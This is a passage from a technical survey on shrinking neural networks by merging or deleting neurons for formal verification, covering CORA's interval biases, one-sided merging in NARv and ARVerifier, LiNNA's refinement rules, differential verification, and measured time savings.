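Each $z_m(\mathbf{x})$ in the last sum lies in $[l_m, u_m]$, so $b_n$ plus that sum lies in the interval $\hat b_n$. The kept neurons have the same incoming weights and biases as before. The original value of $h_n(\mathbf{x})$ is therefore one of the values the abstract network allows.

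The rest of the proof is by induction over the layers. Both networks receive the same input. If the abstract network's possible values include the original network's values in one layer, they also include them in the next, because CORA computes both the intervals and the zonotopes from sets that contain the original values. The argument uses no samples and works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately.

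The bucket's centre does not appear in the bias formula either. Ladner and Althoff describe the method as replacing a bucket's neurons with one constant neuron, but each deleted neuron contributes its own interval, whichever bucket it was in. The error therefore depends on the widths of these intervals, not on how similar the neurons are. CORA only uses buckets with at least two neurons, but deleting a single neuron with a narrow interval would be just as safe.

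### What the intervals lose

An interval bias keeps no record of how a deleted neuron depends on the input. For $y = 2 + p - q$ the calculation gives

$$y \in 2 + [0, 0.5] - [0, 1.5] = [0.5, 2.5],$$

but the true range is $[1, 2]$. The lower bound of 0.5 would require $p = 0$ and $q = 1.5$ at the same input, and $q$ is always three times $p$.

The repaired lifting formula from the previous section keeps $p$ as a representative, so it makes different errors:

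| Method | $y = 2 - p - q$ | $y = 2 + p - q$ |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 2] | [1, 2] |
| Interval biases | [0, 2] | [0.5, 2.5] |
| Repaired lifting, region radius 1 | [0, 3] | [1, 3] |

Neither method is always better. Both are sound, so one could combine them, which would narrow the second network's range to $[1, 2.5]$.

The difference is clearest when two neurons are exact duplicates. Suppose they always have the same value, which can be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Merging one into the other gives the correct value, zero, while deleting both and using their intervals gives $[-10, 10]$. CORA would delete them only if the tolerance were at least 5, so in practice it would keep both.

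Bounds can also become looser later in the network. If a deleted neuron with interval $[0, 1]$ feeds two active neurons with weight 1, each receives an interval bias of width 1. Subtracting one active neuron's output from the other's should cancel the deleted neuron's contribution, but CORA treats the two biases as independent, so the difference gains an error of up to 1 in either direction.

When a whole layer goes into the buckets, the method becomes plain interval arithmetic, as Ladner and Althoff point out in the first version of *Specification-Driven Neural Network Reduction for Scalable Formal Verification*. This happened to $p$ and $q$ above. They were the only hidden neurons, so the "abstract network" is just an interval for $y$.

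### Which neurons the buckets remove

Ladner and Althoff varied the tolerance on two MNIST networks with six hidden layers of 200 neurons, one with sigmoid activations and one with ReLU. The table gives their results for a pixel tolerance of 0.005. "Verified" is the number of images verified with the abstract network as a percentage of those verified with the original.

| Bucket tolerance | Sigmoid: neurons left (%) | Sigmoid: verified (%) | ReLU: neurons left (%) | ReLU: verified (%) |
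|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.9 | 69 | 55.0 | 76 |
| 0.01 | 37.0 | 99 | 55.0 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 42.4 | 100 | 55.7 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 51.5 | 100 | 56.1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 63.8 | 100 | 56.2 | 100 |

For the sigmoid network, a larger tolerance removes many more neurons but eventually makes the bounds too loose. For the ReLU network, the tolerance has little effect. Reducing it by a factor of 1,000 brings back only about 1% of the network's neurons, so nearly all the deleted ones must output zero, or almost zero, across the whole region. Deleting a neuron that always outputs zero causes no error, even if no other neuron behaves similarly. These results are therefore good evidence for removing inactive ReLUs, but they provide little evidence about merging active neurons with similar behaviour.

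The number of inactive neurons depends on both the region and the network. With a pixel tolerance of 0.001 and a bucket tolerance of 0.0001, only 28.8% of the ReLU network's neurons remain, because fewer ReLUs can switch on within a smaller region. In three other MNIST networks with layers of 256 ReLUs, 5% to 15% of the neurons remain, and the abstract networks are still precise enough to verify every image.

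Dynamic buckets matter more in convolutional networks, whose early layers preserve the layout of the image. Neighbouring pixels often have similar values that are far from both 0 and 1. In a convolutional sigmoid network, static buckets removed hardly any neurons, while dynamic ones removed most of the second layer.

Because the intervals come from one input region, the abstract network is valid only for that region and its subsets. A new image therefore requires a new abstract network, but a verifier that splits a region into smaller pieces can reduce the network once and reuse it for every piece. Ladner and Althoff did this on an ACAS Xu query with an abstract network that had 61% of the original neurons.

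### Merging in one direction

Elboher and colleagues merge neurons without computing any intervals. Their abstract network's output is never lower than the original's, so proving that the abstract output stays below a limit proves the same for the original.

The method requires a network with a single output, but a few extra neurons can convert other queries to this form. For local robustness with label $c$, one can add a neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(D_j - D_c)$ for every other label $j$ and take their sum as the output. The sum is positive exactly when another label has a higher score than $c$, so proving that it never exceeds zero shows that no label scores higher than $c$, although one could still tie with it.

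The next step is to make every hidden neuron push the output in one direction only. Call a neuron increasing if raising its value can only raise the output or leave it unchanged, and decreasing if raising its value can only lower the output or leave it unchanged. The output itself is increasing. Working backwards, suppose every neuron $n$ in the next layer already has a sign $s_n$, which is 1 if it is increasing and −1 if it is decreasing. Each neuron $v$ then becomes two copies with the same incoming weights and bias as $v$. They divide its outgoing weights between them:

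$$w_{n,v^+} = \begin{cases} w_{n,v} & \text{if } w_{n,v}\, s_n > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad w_{n,v^-} = \begin{cases} w_{n,v} & \text{if } w_{n,v}\, s_n < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The copy $v^+$ is increasing, because it raises increasing neurons and lowers decreasing ones. The copy $v^-$ does the opposite, so it is decreasing. Together they contribute exactly what $v$ did, so the network's output doesn't change. Liu and colleagues introduced this version and built it into the tool NARv. The older method needs more copies because it also separates positive from negative outgoing weights.

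Two increasing neurons $i$ and $j$ in the same layer can now merge into a neuron $k$. For every neuron $r$ in the previous layer and $n$ in the next, the new weights and bias are

$$\bar w_{k,r} = \max(w_{i,r}, w_{j,r}), \qquad \bar b_k = \max(b_i, b_j), \qquad \bar w_{n,k} = w_{n,i} + w_{n,j}.$$

Merging two decreasing neurons uses the minimum instead of the maximum. The outgoing weights add up as in DeepAbstract, but the merged neuron is new rather than an existing representative.

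The proof for increasing neurons is short. If the previous layer's values $z_r$ are not negative, then

$$\sum_r \bar w_{k,r}\, z_r + \bar b_k \;\ge\; \sum_r w_{i,r}\, z_r + b_i,$$

and the same holds for $j$. The merged activation is therefore at least as large as both original activations. Its outgoing weights are positive or zero towards increasing neurons and negative or zero towards decreasing ones, so the larger activation can only raise the output. Each merge compares the network just before it with the network just after it, so the guarantee holds for any number of merges.

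The condition $z_r \ge 0$ always holds after a ReLU, but inputs can be negative, and then the merged network's output can be smaller than the original's. For example, in $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x)$ the larger incoming weight is −1, so the merged network computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. At $x = -1$ the original network outputs 3 and the merged network outputs 2. Elboher and colleagues mention the condition when they explain an example, but the lemma in the NARv paper omits it and is stated for every input. If an input is never below $l$, we can satisfy the condition by writing the input as $l + t$ with $t \ge 0$ and moving the constant part into the biases.

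### How loose one-sided merging can be

The maximum can combine the weight of one neuron with the bias of another. In the earlier one-sided merge of $p$ and $q$, the new neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)$ takes its slope from $q$ and its bias from $p$. At $x = 1$ it outputs 2, although $p$ and $q$ are both zero there. DeepAbstract's merge would cause no error at that sample, but the one-sided merge gives a bound that holds everywhere.

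For $y = 2 - p - q$ on the region from 0.5 to 1.5, this merge gives only the bound $y \ge -5$, as the previous section showed. Shifting the input handles negative inputs and also tightens the bound. With $x = 0.5 + t$, the neurons are $\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(3t - 1.5)$, which merge into $\mathrm{ReLU}(3t - 0.5)$. This neuron is at most 2.5, so $y \ge 2 - 2 \cdot 2.5 = -3$. Writing $x = 1.5 - t$ instead, which measures down from the top of the region, gives the merged neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 - t)$ and the bound $y \ge -1$. The true minimum is 0, so all three bounds are loose, but part of the looseness comes from how the input is written rather than from differences between the neurons.

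Liu and colleagues add a second operation, Freeze, for cases where merging is too loose. It replaces an increasing neuron with its upper bound over the input region, or a decreasing neuron with its lower bound, and moves this constant into the next layer's biases. Freeze is a one-sided version of CORA's interval bias. For $y = 2 - p - q$, freezing $p$ at 0.5 and $q$ at 1.5 gives the exact minimum of 0. For $y = 2 + p - q$, Freeze gives a lower bound of 0.5, the same as CORA.

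In an example from the NARv paper, the original network outputs 5 for a certain input. Merging two of its neurons raises the output to 15, while freezing one of them raises it to only 7.

NARv computes all the bounds once, on the original network. But merging neurons in an early layer changes the values in later layers, so the original bounds may no longer apply there. Liu and colleagues prove that any mixture of merges and freezes produces the same network as a sequence in which all the freezes come first, from the last layer to the first. A freeze never changes the layers before it, so in that order the original bounds are still valid at every step.

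### Choosing pairs with the help of samples

Any merge between neurons of the same type is sound, so the tools can choose pairs in whatever way keeps the abstract network precise. One strategy of Elboher and colleagues finds the largest gap between the corresponding incoming weights of each pair of neurons, then merges the pair for which this gap is smallest. For three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), the largest gaps are 3 for the first and second, 2 for the second and third, and 1 for the first and third, so the strategy merges the first and third.

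NARv instead starts with the neuron whose interval has the lowest midpoint $V$, which it treats as the least important. It then compares the estimated loss from freezing this neuron, which is half the width of its interval, with the estimated loss from merging it with another. To estimate the merging loss, NARv multiplies the relative change in each neuron's incoming weights by that neuron's $V$ and adds the two results. With the increasing neurons $p$ and $q$ from $y = 2 - p - q$, the midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75, so NARv starts with $p$. Merging would change $p$'s incoming weight from 1 to 3, a relative change of 2, and leave $q$'s at 3, so the estimated loss is $2 \cdot 0.25 + 0 \cdot 0.75 = 0.5$. Freezing $p$ has an estimated loss of only 0.25, so NARv freezes it.

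After each step, both tools can run a set of sample inputs through the abstract network and stop once one of these inputs violates the property.

ARVerifier gives the samples a larger role. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, keep NARv's division into increasing and decreasing neurons and its rule for merging, but choose each pair by a similarity score. The score has four ingredients:

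- Interval similarity is the length of the overlap between the two neurons' intervals divided by the length of their union. ARVerifier computes the intervals with DeepPoly's method.
- Value difference compares the neurons' activations on the samples.
- Weight difference measures how far the merge would move the incoming weights.
- A depth factor favours merges in later layers.

For $p$ and $q$ on the region from 0.5 to 1.5, the intervals overlap by 0.5 and together cover 1.5, so the interval similarity is one third. The incoming weights differ by 2. If the samples are 0 and 1, the value difference is zero, which wrongly suggests that the neurons are similar. The same coincidence led to a false certificate in DeepAbstract. In ARVerifier, it can at worst lead to a loose merge that causes a false alarm, which refinement must then remove.

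Much of the large reduction in network size that Liu, Dong and colleagues credit to ARVerifier only reverses the earlier doubling. The table gives the average number of neurons after the initial abstraction, with a pixel tolerance of 0.02 for the MNIST networks. The original sizes count hidden neurons.

| Network | Original | ARVerifier | NARv | Elboher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 267 | 274 | 986 |
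| MNIST, 2 hidden layers | 512 | 560 | 533 | 1,834 |
| MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 1,024 | 998 | 1,132 | 2,453 |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers | 1,536 | 1,484 | 1,684 | 4,962 |

ARVerifier's abstract networks range from 11% smaller than the original to 9% larger. In this comparison, the method of Elboher and colleagues starts with networks about three times the original size. Elboher and colleagues had better results when they first merged as much as possible, leaving at most four neurons per hidden layer, and then restored neurons as needed. The final ACAS Xu networks in those experiments averaged 269 neurons, compared with 310 in the original, counting inputs and outputs.

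### Proofs that a program can check

The program may have bugs even when the theorem is correct. The two-part proofs proposed in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* would let a separate, simpler program check the result. Marabou, an existing verifier, can already produce the part about the abstract network. The new part shows that CORA's abstraction is sound.

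This second part follows the construction of the abstract network, starting from the original network, which counts as an abstract network whose interval biases all have zero width. Layer by layer, the checker confirms that each merge's new weight matrices equal the old ones with the deleted neurons' rows and columns removed, and that the interval added to the next layer equals the deleted neurons' outgoing weights multiplied by their intervals. If both are correct, a merge can add possible outputs for an input but never remove any, so the final set always contains the original network's output.

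The checker also has to confirm the neurons' intervals, since the rest of the check depends on them. For $y = 2 - p - q$, it would recompute $[0, 0.5]$ and $[0, 1.5]$ from the input region. If a program supplied $[0, 0]$ for both neurons because they output zero on every sample, the check would fail.

The checker does not need to search for good buckets, so it can be slow and careful. For example, it could use exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

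Marabou expects each bias to be a single number. The paper gives two ways to encode an interval bias $[b_n^-, b_n^+]$. One replaces the equation for the weighted sum with a pair of inequalities,

$$\sum_m w_{n,m}\, z_m + b_n^- \;\le\; h_n \;\le\; \sum_m w_{n,m}\, z_m + b_n^+ ,$$

and the other adds an input variable that can take any value in the interval. Other verifiers could use the second encoding too.

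Marabou's proofs grow with the number of case splits, so a smaller network should also have a shorter proof. The paper presents work in progress and leaves the implementation and measurements for later, so this prediction is untested.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Another way to make a clustered network safe is to merge first and then prove how far its output can be from the original's. Differential verification does this for pairs of similar networks. *ReluDiff* (2020) states the task as proving that

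$$|f'(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x})| < \epsilon \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{x} \text{ in the input region.}$$

Bounding two networks separately and subtracting the results gives loose bounds on their difference. If a network's output ranges over $[0, 2]$, comparing the network with itself this way gives a difference of $[-2, 2]$ instead of zero. ReluDiff avoids this by bounding the difference between corresponding neurons and carrying these bounds forward layer by layer. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightens the bounds and names compressed networks as a main application. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) applies the newer tool VeryDiff to networks that have been pruned and retrained.

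Nobody appears to have published a test of these tools on a network made by clustering activations, but the technique fits the problem well. If, for every input in the region, each score of the abstract network is within $\epsilon$ of the original's and the abstract network's top score leads by more than $2\epsilon$, then the original network gives the same label throughout the region.

A merged network has fewer neurons than the original, so some of the original neurons have no counterpart to compare with. Writing the merged network at full size gives every neuron a counterpart. Each deleted neuron stays in place and keeps its outgoing weights, but it receives the incoming weights and bias of its representative. This full-size network computes the same function as the merged one.

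In the running example, the original neuron $q$ then corresponds to a copy of $p$, and their difference $q - p$ lies in $[0, 1]$ over the region. For $y = 2 - p - q$, the abstract output is $2 - 2p$, which lies in $[1, 2]$, and subtracting $q - p$ gives $[0, 2]$. For $y = 2 + p - q$, the abstract output is always 2, and subtracting $q - p$ gives $[1, 2]$. Both ranges are exact, which neither interval biases nor the repaired lifting formula achieved. They are tighter because the bounds on $q - p$ show that $q$ is never below $p$, which cannot be inferred from a region radius of 1. A tool would need equally tight bounds on the difference to get the same result, and simpler rules give only $[-1, 1]$.

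The drawback is that NeuroDiff bounds the neurons of both networks as well as their differences, so it has to analyse the full-sized original, which merging was supposed to avoid. For a single robustness query, this may take longer than verifying the original directly. The approach makes more sense when one bound on the difference, proved over a large region, can be reused for many later queries on the smaller network.

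## Refinement after a spurious counterexample

Even when the original network has the required property, a proof on the abstract network can fail in two ways, and each gives a tool different information about which neurons to restore.

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes using a spurious counterexample from the verifier to guide refinement. A tool can run this input through the original and merged networks and compare them neuron by neuron to find where merging introduced the error.

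In the other case, the bounds are too wide to prove the property and there is no input to examine. Ashok and colleagues ran into this with a 6×300 MNIST network that DeepPoly could verify directly for 197 of 200 images. They merged neurons in layers 3 to 6 and tried to lift the proofs:

| Neurons removed (layers 3, 4, 5, 6) | Reduction rate (%) | Images certified by lifting |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3 | 190 |
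| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1 | 63 |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4 | 0 |

These certificates rely on the faulty lifting formula, so they are not proofs, but they show how suddenly lifting can fail. In the last row, DeepPoly still verified the abstract network for 196 images. The abstract network has no counterexample for those images, so searching for one could not have guided a refinement. Wide bounds also do not show what caused the failure. For three of the 200 images, DeepPoly could not verify even the original network, so restoring neurons would not have helped.

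### Refining without a counterexample

Ashok and colleagues suggest restoring neurons wherever the lifted bounds become too loose. They leave this to future work, so DeepAbstract has no refinement step.

Such a step could use the repaired lifting formula to measure how much each removed neuron loosens the bounds. A removed neuron with outgoing weight $w$ and region radius $\rho$ widens the next neuron's bounds by $|w|\rho$ on each side. For example, a neuron with radius 1 and weight 0.1 contributes 0.1, while one with radius 0.2 and weight 2 contributes 0.4, so restoring the second would tighten the bounds more even though its radius is smaller. A full score would also have to include the weights of later layers.

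CORA refines without a counterexample by adjusting the tolerance of its merge buckets. As *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* explains, it sets a target for the share of neurons to keep, starting very low, and searches for a tolerance that meets the target:

1. Try a tolerance of 0.1, and multiply it by ten until few enough neurons remain.
2. Repeatedly halve the range of possible tolerances until the remaining share is close to the target.
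3. Try to verify the property with the reduced network. If the bounds are too wide, raise the target and search again.

If the target reaches 100%, CORA uses the original network. For one difficult MNIST image of a six, with a pixel tolerance of 0.01, the proof succeeded once CORA kept 30% of a sigmoid network's neurons. On three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, it kept about 10% of the neurons on average.

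A smaller tolerance tends to restore the neurons with the widest intervals. This is reasonable because wide intervals cause most of the error, but it ignores the outgoing weights. The search also cannot reach every target. If 44% of a layer's ReLUs always output zero, they fit the bucket at zero however small the tolerance is, so at most 56% of the layer can remain and a target of 70% is impossible. Deleting these neurons causes no error, so a tool can stop the search there.

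### How LiNNA chooses a neuron to restore

LiNNA's refinement starts from individual inputs that the abstract network labels differently from the original network. These counterexamples do not come from a verifier. Chau and colleagues note that an input violating some other specification could also serve as a counterexample. They propose three rules for choosing which removed neuron to restore.

The difference rule compares each removed neuron's activation in the original network with the weighted sum that replaced it. It restores the neuron with the largest difference on the counterexample.

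The look-ahead rule tries restoring each removed neuron in turn and measures how close the abstract network's output comes to the original's. It then restores the neuron that brings the two outputs closest together.

Suppose merging has removed neurons e and f. On the counterexample, e's replacement is too high by 2 and its weight to the output is 0.1, so it raises the output by 0.2. The replacement for f is too high by 0.5 and its weight is 3, so it raises the output by 1.5. The difference rule restores e and leaves an error of 1.5, while look-ahead restores f and leaves an error of 0.2.

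The gradient rule estimates this effect on the output without trying every neuron. It uses a loss function to measure the difference between the two networks' outputs, then simulates one training step on the incoming weights of the basis neurons. This step changes the weighted sums that replace the removed neurons. The rule is meant to favour a neuron if restoring it would move its value in the same direction as the training step.

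The printed formula does not match this description. Let $c$ be the weighted sum on the counterexample, $c'$ its value after the simulated step and $z$ the removed neuron's original activation. The paper's score is $(c' - z)(c - z)$. If $c = 5$ and $z = 3$, restoring the neuron lowers the value. A training step that also lowers it, to 4, scores $1 \cdot 2 = 2$, but a step that raises it to 6 scores $3 \cdot 2 = 6$. The product $(c' - c)(z - c)$ would fit the description, since it gives 2 for the first step and −2 for the second. The program may use a different formula from the paper.

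### Putting a neuron back

Restoring a neuron reverses the changes that LiNNA made when it removed the neuron. Let $i$ be the neuron, $\ell$ its layer and $\alpha_{i,j}$ the coefficients of its replacement. LiNNA takes the added weight away from each basis neuron $j$ and gives neuron $i$ its own outgoing weights again:

$$\tilde W^{(\ell)}_{*,j} \leftarrow \tilde W^{(\ell)}_{*,j} - \alpha_{i,j} W^{(\ell)}_{*,i}, \qquad \tilde W^{(\ell)}_{*,i} \leftarrow W^{(\ell)}_{*,i} .$$

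In the earlier example $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{u} + 2\mathbf{v}$, removing the third neuron, which had an outgoing weight of 4, raised the other two weights from 2 and 1 to 6 and 9. Restoring the neuron with its weight of 4 returns the other two to $6 - 1 \cdot 4 = 2$ and $9 - 2 \cdot 4 = 1$.

The incoming weights need more care, because some of the neurons that used to feed neuron $i$ may also have gone. LiNNA therefore keeps a record $d_{j,i}$ of the total weight it has added between neuron $j$ of the preceding layer and neuron $i$. For every neuron $j$ still present in that layer, it sets

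$$\tilde w^{(\ell-1)}_{i,j} = w^{(\ell-1)}_{i,j} + d^{(\ell-1)}_{j,i} .$$

Suppose neuron $i$ originally computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(3r + 2t)$ from neurons $r$ and $t$, and LiNNA has replaced $t$ by $0.5r$. The record then contains $0.5 \cdot 2 = 1$, so the restored neuron receives $r$ with weight $3 + 1 = 4$. Finally, LiNNA updates the record for layer $\ell$ by subtracting the weight it took back from the basis neurons.

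The restored neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(4r)$, which equals its original value only where $t = 0.5r$ or where both versions output zero. In general, only neurons in the first hidden layer are certain to regain their exact values, because LiNNA never changes the inputs. Errors in other layers can persist until LiNNA restores neurons in earlier layers.

### How well the three rules worked

Chau and colleagues removed half the neurons from MNIST networks with three to six hidden layers of 100 neurons. For each network, they collected 1,000 images that the abstract network labelled differently from the original, and counted how many neurons each rule had to restore to correct the label.

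| Rule | Neurons restored | Average time per repair | Median time, by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | most | under 1 s | 0.02–0.03 s |
| Gradient | fewer | about 1 s | 0.05–0.08 s |
| Look-ahead | fewest (median 1 to 2) | about 4 s | 1.1–2.4 s |

The medians are the better guide to speed, because a few runs lasted for hours. Chau and colleagues attribute the longest run of the difference rule to a machine problem. Look-ahead is slow because it tests every removed neuron before each restoration, which means 300 candidates in the largest network.

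Look-ahead mostly restored neurons in the first hidden layer and few or none in later layers. The other two rules restored neurons more evenly across layers, although they too favoured the first layer in deeper networks.

Restoring the fewest neurons did not give the most accurate network. In another test, on a 5×100 MNIST network, Chau and colleagues removed extra neurons and then restored some. For example, they reduced the network by 90% and restored neurons until the reduction rate was 80%. With the difference rule, the resulting network was more accurate on test images than one reduced directly by 80%. Look-ahead and the gradient rule did less well.

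They explain that reduction and refinement use different criteria, and that refinement can focus on the inputs at hand. Look-ahead may do worse because it considers only the final output for one image. It can choose a neuron because restoring it happens to offset other errors on that image, while the difference rule restores neurons that LiNNA has approximated badly. The test supports reducing too far and then restoring neurons, at least with the difference rule, but it measures accuracy and involves no proofs.

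### Restoring neurons in one-sided networks

ARVerifier, NARv and the older tool of Elboher and colleagues refine abstract networks whose output is never lower than the original network's. A spurious counterexample means the abstract network's output is too high at some input, so the tool has to lower that output by splitting a merged neuron.

The three neurons from the earlier example have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). Here they are all increasing, with no biases and an outgoing weight of 1 each. The property to verify is that the output does not exceed 9 for $x_1$ between 0 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. At the input (1, 0) the neurons output 1, 4 and 2, so the original network outputs 7. Merging all three gives a neuron with incoming weights (4, −1) and an outgoing weight of 3, so the abstract network outputs 12 at the same input. Because only the abstract output exceeds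 9, (1, 0) is a spurious counterexample.

Elboher and colleagues score each original neuron by how much its activation differs from the merged neuron's, multiplied by the largest difference between their incoming weights. This score can overrate a weight that has no effect on the output at the counterexample, such as any weight on $x_2$ here, since $x_2$ is zero.

ARVerifier's score, described in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, corrects for this. It multiplies the change in each incoming weight by the value that weight receives on the counterexample. It also accounts for how the outgoing weights would change, and favours neurons in earlier layers because restoring them affects more of the network. The table shows only the part of the score that comes from incoming weights.

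| Neuron split off | Score of Elboher and colleagues | ARVerifier, incoming weights | Abstract output at (1, 0) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 3 · 3 = 9 | 3 | 9 |
| (4, −1) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| (2, −3) | 2 · 2 = 4 | 2 | 10 |

Both measures favour splitting off the neuron (1, −2), but splitting off (4, −1) lowers the output more. The merged neuron's large weights come from (4, −1), so once that neuron is split off, the other two can merge with the smaller weights (2, −2). Both measures give (4, −1) a score of zero because they compare each neuron with the current merged neuron, not with the group that would remain. A look-ahead rule like LiNNA's would find the better split. Choosing the worse split affects only speed, since every split gives a sound network.

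After each refinement, the new output should lie between the original output and the previous abstract output:

$$N(\mathbf{x}) \le \bar N_{\text{new}}(\mathbf{x}) \le \bar N_{\text{old}}(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for every input } \mathbf{x} \text{ in the region.}$$

The left inequality keeps the method sound, and the right one ensures that an input that already meets the limit will still meet it after later refinements.

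Liu and colleagues show that restoring neurons in an arbitrary order can break this condition. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both output 1 and feed neurons 3 and 4, with weights 3 and 1 into neuron 3 and weights 1 and 3 into neuron 4. Merging 1 with 2 adds their outgoing weights, so neurons 3 and 4 each receive a weight of 4. Merging 3 with 4 then keeps the larger weight, which is also 4. If the tool separates 1 and 2 but leaves 3 and 4 merged, the merged neuron takes the larger weight from each of neurons 1 and 2, which is 3 in both cases. Its weighted sum rises from 4 to 6, so the refined network is coarser than before.

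NARv avoids this by recording which merges depend on others and undoing a merge only when no remaining merge depends on it. Here it would separate 3 and 4 first. It also restores neurons until the counterexample disappears, and only then calls the verifier again. This makes sense because running a network on one input takes far less computation than verifying it.

The ARVerifier paper criticizes NARv's record for restricting the choice of neurons. It states without proof that its own refinement satisfies both inequalities. Elboher and colleagues recalculate the weights from the original network and the current groups, which is safe if the calculation always merges later layers before earlier ones.

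### A repaired input and its neighbours

Removing one spurious counterexample can leave others. If the tool uses either measure, it splits off (1, −2), and the abstract output at (1, 0) falls to exactly 9, which meets the limit. But at the nearby input (1.1, 0), the abstract output is $1.1 + 2 \cdot 4.4 = 9.9$ while the original output is 7.7, so the verifier can return this input as a new spurious counterexample. Splitting off (4, −1) instead would have kept the abstract output at or below 8.8 across the region, and one refinement would have been enough.

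If an input meets the requirement by a margin, the inputs closest to it meet it too, because ReLU networks are continuous. The size of this safe neighbourhood depends on how quickly the scores can change. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.1 after a repair, and a change of $d$ in every pixel can move each score by up to $10d$. The lead can shrink by up to $20d$, so the label is guaranteed only for changes below 0.005. A query with a pixel tolerance of 0.02 would still need a new proof.

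With LiNNA, a repair can increase the error on other inputs, because the errors from different replacements can have opposite signs and cancel. Suppose two replacements change an image's score by +1 and −0.8, for a total error of 0.2. If LiNNA restores the first neuron to correct another image, the error on this one becomes −0.8. Chau and colleagues counted the restorations needed for individual images and did not check the inputs around them.

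### Why the loop ends, and what it can cost

Elboher and colleagues argue that the loop always ends. The tool does all its merging at the start, and each refinement restores at least one of the $k$ neurons that merging removed. After at most $k$ refinements, the tool has restored them all and the network computes the same function as the original. Any counterexample is then real, so the verifier runs at most $k + 1$ times.

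The argument assumes that each run of the verifier ends. An answer is guaranteed only if the verifier is also complete. With an incomplete verifier, the loop still stops, but it may reach the original network without finding a proof or a counterexample. The same reasoning applies to LiNNA, because subtracting all the added weights gives back the original network, and to CORA, if each new target is higher by at least some fixed amount.

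After the preparation step of Elboher and colleagues, an ACAS Xu network can have 1,200 hidden neurons. Merging as much as possible reduces these to at most 24, and restoring the rest one at a time could take 1,176 refinements.

The total verification time depends on how quickly the time per run grows as neurons are restored. If each restored neuron doubled the time, all the runs together would take less than twice as long as the last one. If the time hardly changed, the total would be about $k + 1$ times that of a single run. In the worst case, the last run is harder than verifying the original network directly, because the fully restored network still contains the extra copies from the preparation step. A tool could avoid this by switching to the original network once the abstract one has grown to the same size.

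Elboher and colleagues' experiments suggest that such growth occurs. In one comparison on ACAS Xu, the abstract networks that settled the queries averaged 385 neurons, more than the original's 310. On 900 robustness queries, the average was only 104 neurons, but the loop solved 805 within the 20-hour limit, while Marabou solved 893 on the original networks.

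## How much verification time is saved

The refinement loop of Elboher and colleagues solved fewer queries than Marabou did on the original networks, so a smaller network does not always give a faster answer. The published timings also measure different tasks. Some experiments verify the abstract network as a replacement for the original, some lift a proof from the abstract network to the original, and some run a refinement loop until it reaches a verdict on the original.

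### Verifying the abstract network as a replacement

The most striking saving came from the least demanding task, in which Ashok and colleagues ran DeepPoly on their MNIST networks and on merged versions that had lost less than 1% accuracy. DeepPoly hit a one-hour time limit on the 6×1000 network, but finished in under 21 minutes on the merged version, which has 61.7% fewer neurons. Merging took an additional 14 to 214 seconds per network, which would still keep the total below 25 minutes.

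The full saving is unknown because verification of the original network reached the time limit. DeepPoly's computation grows roughly with the cube of the layer width, so cutting every layer to 38% of its width should cut the computation to about 6%. This suggests the original network would have needed about six hours, but the estimate is rough because merging shrinks some layers more than others.

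The proof obtained in 21 minutes applies only to the merged network, which is enough for someone who deploys that network. But anyone free to change networks could also train a smaller one from the start, and the timings don't cover that option because they compare each merged network only with the original network.

### Lifting the proof to the original network

Ashok and colleagues timed the full procedure on a 6×300 network with 200 images. Running DeepPoly directly on the original network took 48 minutes and verified 197 images. At a reduction rate of 14.7%, the full procedure took 36 minutes and verified 195. Merging took 13 seconds, lifting took 5 seconds, and running DeepPoly took nearly all the rest.

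These certificates used sample radii, so they are not proofs. A sound version would also have to compute region radii, and the 36 minutes do not include that work.

An image that lifting cannot certify has to be verified on the original network. The last column of the table adds the time this takes, which is 14.4 seconds per image.

| Neurons removed (layers 3, 4, 5, 6) | Reduction rate (%) | Images certified | Time (min) | Time including rechecks (min) |
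|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 197 | 48 | 48 |
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3 | 195 | 36 | 37 |
| 25, 25, 100, 100 | 13.9 | 190 | 36 | 38 |
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7 | 195 | 36 | 37 |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3 | 190 | 36 | 38 |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1 | 63 | 35 | 68 |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4 | 0 | 34 | 82 |

At best, lifting saves about 11 of the 48 minutes. The saving disappears when about 50 of the 200 images fail. Merging more neurons, going from 13.3% to 19.4%, saves only two minutes and loses every certificate. The choice of layer also matters. Removing ten more neurons from layer 3 loses five certificates, while removing 25 more from layer 4 loses none. Removing a further 50 from layer 4 loses 127.

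*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* summarizes these results with the remark that clustering keeps 80–90% of the neurons once formal bounds are required. The rows with merging in the table keep between 81% and 87%, so the remark describes lifting with sample radii. There seems to be no measurement of how many neurons a sound version would keep.

### CORA's savings with sound bounds

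CORA's interval biases cover every input in the region, so its timings are for proofs about the original network. Ladner and Althoff timed the ACAS Xu query in which they reused one reduced network, with 61% of the neurons, on every piece of the input region. Including the time to reduce the network, the average over ten runs fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, a saving of 43%.

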